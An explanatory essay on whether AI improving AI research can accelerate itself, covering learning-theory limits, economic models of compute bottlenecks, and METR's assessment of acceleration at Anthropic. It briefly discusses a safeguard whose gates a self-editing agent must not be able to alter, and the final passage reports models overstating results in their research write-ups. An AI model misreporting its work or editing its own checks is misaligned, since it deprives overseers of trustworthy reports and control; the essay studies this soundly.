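Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a safeguard with two gates. An edit must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity the designers capped in advance. Each accepted edit very probably reduces the true error. Suppose the error starts at 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 per cent, and each edit must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The agent can make at most 20 edits. To improve further, it needs a larger family and therefore more data. The agent also must not be able to edit the gates, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect them.

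The theorem assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is not true of an agent that chooses its own experiences. It also gives only a worst-case bound. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn well.

Real computers have finite memory, so their VC dimension is always finite, but the resulting bound can still be too loose to help. An agent that can rewrite a megabyte of its own code could have a VC dimension of up to about eight million, while SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

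### How little outside information is enough

These theorems rule out learning facts about the world that a system's inputs don't contain. They also rule out improvement through perfect imitation alone and worst-case guarantees for a system whose flexibility grows without limit. They don't rule out superintelligence, because a system could become much more capable by working out the consequences of the information it already has.

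Much AI research is of this kind. Running a new training method on a computer is enough to show whether it lowers a model's error on a fixed collection of text. The main constraint on such experiments is computing power, not missing information. Research on whether a drug is safe, by contrast, needs data from outside the computer.

Where a system does need outside information, nobody knows the minimum amount. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises the question of how much data it takes to prevent collapse, but preventing collapse is much less demanding than continuing to improve. Zenil and colleagues' condition concerns the share of outside data, not how informative each piece is.

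The experiment with hidden programs suggests that choosing questions well could make a large difference. The system needed about seven rounds on average to identify a program when it asked about random positions, but about five when it asked where the leading candidates disagreed. Singling out one of 11,250 equally likely programs takes about 13.5 bits, and the system started with eight of those bits, so five questions is close to the least possible. A more capable system might similarly learn more from each laboratory experiment by choosing experiments better. How many experiments this could save is unclear, since scientists rarely have a complete list of possible explanations to choose from.

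## Whether compute and diminishing returns stop the loop

A self-improving system could learn a great deal by running experiments on its own chips, as long as it has enough chips and useful discoveries don't become too rare. Economists have studied the same problem in other industries for decades, and their models give a fairly exact condition for when progress speeds up or slows down.

### When progress speeds itself up

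The model of Cunningham and colleagues starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. One measure of A, based on the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Each rise in A affects the speed of later improvements in two ways. The effect is partly direct, because earlier discoveries may provide tools for new ones or use up the easy ones. A rise in A also increases capability, C, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps find the next improvement.

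An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Let a be the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to A itself, b its elasticity with respect to C, and c the elasticity of C with respect to A. If human labour and compute stay constant, progress keeps accelerating when:

E = a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 2. A 1 per cent rise in A then speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent directly. It also makes the model 2 per cent more capable, which adds another 0.6 per cent, so E is 1.1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI can progress steadily without that extra effort only if the loop through C brings E up to at least 1.

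Small differences in E have large effects. Suppose A starts at 1 and dA/dt, the speed at which it rises, equals A^E:

| E | A at time 5 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |

When E is 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate. When E is 0.9, the percentage rate halves by time 10, but A has still grown about a thousandfold by then. So a loop that fails the condition can still produce a great deal of progress before it fades.

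### What a bottleneck does

E can change over time. Suppose it is 1.1 until time 5, when A reaches 1,024, and a shortage of chips then lowers it to 0.9. We can avoid a sudden change in speed by setting dA/dt to 4 × A^0.9 from then on. The percentage growth rate doubles by time 5, then falls back to its starting value by time 10. At time 10, A is about a million instead of infinite. That is still almost 50 times as high as it would have been with E at 1 throughout, so a temporary acceleration can have large effects.

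Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could run short, including human judgment, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. If AI helps with only some parts of the work, the other parts can also limit the overall gain, as in Thorstad's example of a process with ten steps.

Some components also have a natural ceiling. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast, no matter how good the AI rewriting it is. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's kernels have this kind of limit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process that are easy to check, and progress then slows until AI can improve the other parts too.

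### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To estimate whether the loop is already strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as:

r × s × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. The elasticity s measures how much research effort rises when C does. Research effort includes human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments.

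The unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In the past, models trained with three times the compute have scored about seven points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling A has the same effect. They also estimate that both A and research effort have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1.

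Suppose A triples, so the next model gains seven points. For A to triple again in the same time, research effort must also triple. If the better model is the only source of extra effort, each point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

The actual effect can be estimated from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code. At the time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

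Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has probably not been accelerating by itself over this period. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate because it relies on engineers' own impressions. The survey also appeared with a different model, Mythos Preview. Research depends on compute as well as engineers, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less than that gain.

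But the 9 per cent may also be too low an estimate of the current effect, because it is an average over 16 points and the effect seems to be growing. If the effect had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be about twice the average, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. The figure for A's growth is from 2024 and covers only pre-training. A 2026 estimate of its growth across the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. If that figure is used and the others stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

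Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another way to estimate s, which treats a more capable model as equivalent to extra copies of a weaker one:

s = γ × (share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers)

Estimates based on data from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at the upper end, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers for s to reach the threshold. No outside data exist on that share, though OpenAI's figure suggests it is rising quickly.

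In a note about the paper, two co-authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft". They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Better at research or better at everything

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, an ability Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability. Broad capability, which raises economic output, isn't part of the condition for accelerating algorithms. An AI company's training methods could therefore improve faster and faster while its models improved only slowly at running a business or treating patients.

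Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each gain in A carries over to it. Suppose E is 1.1, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. If each 1 per cent rise in A also reduces the share that carries over by 0.2 per cent, the relevant total for broad capability is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and broad capability grows at a decreasing rate. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising code, but other work required data that nobody had collected.

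This makes premise 4 of the superintelligence argument, that gains on checkable tasks carry over to general ability, more exact. For general ability to accelerate too, the gains must carry over and the carry-over must not shrink too quickly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they also describe how a narrow one could become broad. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

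### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI can supply a huge amount of thinking, but it still needs computers to test its ideas. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs lies between these cases. For an equal mix of research compute K and cognitive labour L, a standard formula for research effort is:

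F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL). The table gives research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, if AI multiplies cognitive labour while compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

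In the last row, no amount of thinking can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a company whose AI can do everything its researchers do. Better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In their model, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is the research input from compute and labour. φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for people or AI copies duplicating each other's work. Growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1 if compute and labour are substitutes, but only when φ > 1 if they are complements.

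For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, an explosion occurs in the first case but not in the second. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are optimistic about the substitutes case. They find that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, as an explosion would require. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers. If much of the progress came from the growing supply of chips, AI researchers without more chips would achieve less than this finding suggests.

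### The same data, two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They assembled 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price. The idea is that a company will replace labour with compute when compute gets cheaper, if it can:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

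This gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. When compute became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee.

But a useful experiment in 2024 needed far more compute than one in 2014, because methods that work in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, measuring compute by the number of training runs of the largest current size it could support. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

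An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 100 times cheaper, wages double, and the largest training run needs 1,000 times as much compute as before. Meanwhile, a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. Measured in raw compute, the company is buying more of what has become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much as before, while wages have only doubled, so the company is spending a growing share on something that has become more expensive relative to labor. This suggests that it can't do without full-size experiments.

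There is some reason to prefer the version with full-size experiments. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. However, this version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, a news report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, so the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent.

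The encouraging result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. These data can't settle whether compute will stop the loop, but they show that we need to find out how large an experiment has to be before its results can be trusted.

### Ways round a shortage of chips

Researchers might learn what they need from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can do 1,000 experiments with the compute it would need for one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The laboratory starts with more experiments, but the number it can run still limits progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results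 from small runs.

More efficient algorithms don't automatically help either. A new method might halve the compute an experiment needs to reach a given result. But if the company also uses that method to train a much more ambitious model, full-size experiments will need more compute, and it can run no more of them than before.

Some methods also help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found pre-training methods improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If progress depends on scale, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies looked for large-scale methods because their supply of chips was growing. With a fixed supply, AI might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories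 already do.

Better planning could also make each experiment more informative. In the test with hidden programs, a system that chose its questions well needed about five rounds instead of seven. AI that works quickly and never gets tired could put far more effort than people do into choosing each experiment.

Finally, AI can pay for more chips. A more capable model brings in more revenue, which buys compute, which helps to produce a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the one through research:

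strength of the research loop + strength of the economic loops > 1

Their 9 per cent estimate gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. The economic loops clearly exist, but nobody has good measurements of their strength. They are slower than software improvements because they require building chips and data centres. AI companies still get most of their money from investors, who may lose patience. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

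### How long each cycle takes

The equation dA/dt = A^E assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but a company has to design, train and test a model before it can contribute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

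Let Tₙ be the length of cycle n and ΔAₙ the improvement it produces. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If every cycle takes six months, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite, even if it squares every cycle. But if the cycles shorten fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even a fixed gain per cycle makes capability infinite within that time.

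Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A new chipmaking technology can take decades, and better pre-training takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping.

Suppose the first cycle takes eight months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and each doubles capability. With no minimum cycle length, capability becomes infinite after 16 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, capability is 16 times its starting level after 15 months and then doubles every month, reaching more than 65,000 times its starting level a year later. A minimum cycle length rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but does not by itself prevent extremely rapid progress.

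Ord expects such growth to be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then to speed up as AI shortens the cycles. It would then become exponential again at a much faster pace, and level off as capability nears some limit. That limit might be well below the best possible intelligence, for instance because neural networks or the available training data restrict what a system can achieve.

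This also affects how to read the 15 per cent threshold. An explosion depends on the whole future course of growth, but a measurement covers only a short part of it. Ord therefore argues that an E above 1 today can't confirm an explosion, and an E below 1 can't rule one out. Such measurements are still evidence, particularly about the next few years, but we also need to know whether E is rising and how far companies can shorten their cycles. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

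### Losses inside the laboratory

In these models, a company can increase research effort by adding more or better AI. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects much of the added effort to be wasted. Lambert accepts that AI now helps to improve AI, but predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to the people who work with it. Lambert says the best researchers combine many ideas and balance many measures, and that most of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last few points of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

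Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents based on the same model also tend to try similar solutions. Since experiments at the largest scale use billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment, managers will continue to argue about who gets to use it.

An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports the point about diminishing returns. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. But the result for agents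 comes from a single run, and a later model might get further before it levels off.

Lambert's argument about human attention will weaken if AI learns to choose and assign the tasks itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel, who thinks that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, an AI can check many of its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from distant areas. But the comparison works best for research with a clear score, and Lambert's main concern is research without one.

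### How much stronger the loop would have to be

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15 per cent is only about 1.7 times 9 per cent.

The product r × s × c is about 0.6 with the figures of Cunningham and colleagues and between 0.1 and 0.2 according to Naam. With Naam's range and Cunningham and colleagues' values for r and c, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Effort would then have risen by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than four, over the 16 points since February 2025. That is plausible, because technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 put their own productivity gains from AI at between 1.4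 and 2 times. A lower return to research, r, would also widen the gap.

Naam is sceptical on both counts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it completes at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it completes at Google. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks, so a rise in benchmark scores may add less to research effort than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the engineers' fourfold figure as a generous upper estimate, and find that even this falls short of the threshold.

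The two sides also disagree about whether s is rising or falling. According to Smith's summary, Naam expects each further gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Both could be right about different periods. The effect could grow at first, because models that can barely program add almost nothing to research, and shrink later, once models have automated most of the work and have less left to add.

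Other economists share some of Naam's doubts. Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress speeding up but each unit of it costing more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers a, the direct effect of past progress, but the loop through C could still offset the drop.

Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. Salvaggio reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But progress can speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because companies are also adding chips and researchers.

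## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

The best measurements of AI speeding up its own development come from AI companies, where staff and many copies of a model work together on the next model. If Anthropic finishes its next Claude sooner, the whole company has become faster, but we can't infer from this whether Claude would make any progress without the staff.

The evidence is relevant to two premises of the argument for superintelligence: that AI can do the work of improving AI, and that better AI systems are better at this work. Both could be true even if AI only assists people. The main difficulty is working out what caused any speed-up, because a company's chips, staff and income grow while its models improve.

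### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this speed-up so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

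METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In the usual form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 0.1, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is 20 points above the difficulty and 98 per cent when it is 40 points above. Another 20 points of capability would add less than two percentage points, so an easy benchmark is a poor measure of the gap between two strong models. METR acknowledges that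 Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to being too easy in this way.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
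| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The bottom of the range implies almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

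Counting unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that one could argue this from public models alone.

The starting date matters too. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so METR's baseline falls almost entirely within a period when progress was already fast. That earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, when there was little evidence that AI made researchers more productive. A new way of training models can apparently almost double the pace of progress, so a steeper curve doesn't by itself show that AI is doing more of the research.

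### What METR could not publish

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and progress without its help would run at 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

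METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this information could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to judge whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

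Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. It also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

The assessment is still worth taking seriously. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding probably does not just reflect their expectations. But the public evidence for the 80 per cent figure is much weaker than the public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster.

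### Dividing the credit between AI and chips

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also needs research compute to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

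speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and R is research compute. Suppose AI makes the researchers twice as productive. If compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But each extra unit of compute is now worth more, because the researchers have more ideas to test:

extra progress from one more unit of compute ∝ (L/R)^0.55

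Doubling L raises this value by 46 per cent. If the price of compute stays the same, it pays the company to add compute until R has also doubled, which returns L/R to its old level. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Because the two effects multiply, the exponents give their shares, 55 per cent for AI and 45 per cent for compute. Dividing the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in these proportions assigns 44 per cent of the total to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. The remaining 20 per cent comes from other factors.

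The constant price is the weak point. Anthropic has to buy or rent the extra chips, or take them away from training and from paying customers, and each further chip may be harder to get. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI, reports that Tadepalli considers a constant price unlikely. If the price of the last unit rises in proportion to R^e, the same calculation gives AI a share of (0.55 + e)/(1 + e) of their joint effect:

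| Price of the last unit when research compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 55% | 44% |
| Rises by 15 per cent | 63% | 50% |
| Doubles | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

The claim that AI's share is less than half depends on a nearly constant price, since a rise of 15 per cent per doubling is enough to bring the share back to half. The broader claim that extra compute deserves a substantial part of the credit holds even if the price rises much faster. It is also stronger if labour and compute are complements. In that case, according to Barlark, AI's share stays under 75 per cent even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

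Anthropic plausibly did add a lot of research compute. One of its researchers described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. The company could also afford more chips, since Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. These are reasons to expect growth in research compute, but figures for how much Anthropic used each month would make the argument much stronger.

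METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added research compute only because AI had made it more useful, neither the extra labour nor the extra compute would have been there without AI, so it makes sense to credit AI with both. But testing whether the acceleration is self-sustaining requires holding compute constant, and Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is the right one for that purpose. If the pace doubles, a 44 per cent share corresponds to a factor of 2^0.44, so AI labour alone would have made progress about 1.36 times as fast.

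Better data would help a lot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its agents.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. An eightfold increase in merged code does not necessarily mean that research has become eight times as fast.

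Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out how much smaller the effect on research is likely to be, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In a simple model:

research output ∝ √(code × other work)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. Each researcher is then as useful as one who does everything about 2.83 times as fast.

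Kwa finds that the estimate of 2.83 barely changes even if code is of little use without the other work. In that case, researchers would spend less of their time on code and more on the rest. For the amount of code to rise eightfold anyway, AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work.

With the same exponent as in Tadepalli's model, and with compute unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times.

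All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024, which is doubtful. In a randomised trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool for one afternoon. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that about half of what remains might be of very low value. The table shows what these corrections do to the estimate:

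| Value of the new code | Increase in useful code | Productivity of researchers | Pace of research with compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| The same work takes 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.09 times | 1.50 times |
| The same work takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half the rest is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.63 times | 1.31 times |

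Kwa's own best guess is that AI makes researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The figure could be higher, since the model assumes AI helps only with code, not with choosing or interpreting experiments. Even so, an eightfold increase in code is compatible with research that is only a third faster. None of the three results reaches METR's central estimate of a doubling, but the code figures stop in June and METR's data run to October.

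### Asking people and timing them

A simpler method is to ask people how much AI helps them, as METR (2026) did in a survey of technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. In answer to one version of the value question, they reported a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

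People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial, which covered February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The respondents who remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 were different people doing different work, but their memories should still be treated with some caution.

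Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October 2026, some put their gain at 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. In an earlier review, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why this failed. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These may well have been the people who gained most from it, so the results would probably understate the benefit. It also became hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

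One way round this is to compare a new model with an older one. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

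This experiment is more direct evidence than the surveys that better AI systems are better at improving AI, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers all got the better model. But it was a pilot with a single task of the kind AI does best, one with a clear score. It also counted only active human time, so the saving for a company would be smaller if the agents with Fable 5 ran for longer by themselves or used more compute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so further experiments won't necessarily be easier.

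### A threshold crossed in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the acceleration.

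The company's position changed quickly during 2026. In April, it called the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated the acceleration at at least 1.5 times. In early November, it said in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

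The filing is therefore the company's forecast, not a second measurement alongside METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's findings already meet the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate of 1.9, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate can't establish that the pace has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

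### Research without the researchers

None of these measurements shows what AI can do when it chooses the ideas itself. Two studies from 2026 tested this more directly, and AI did poorly in both.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

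The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Human researchers may notice this before the next project depends on it, but in a closed loop each round would build on the exaggerated results of the last unless an evaluator caught them. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task either. Because they already knew the human method, their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

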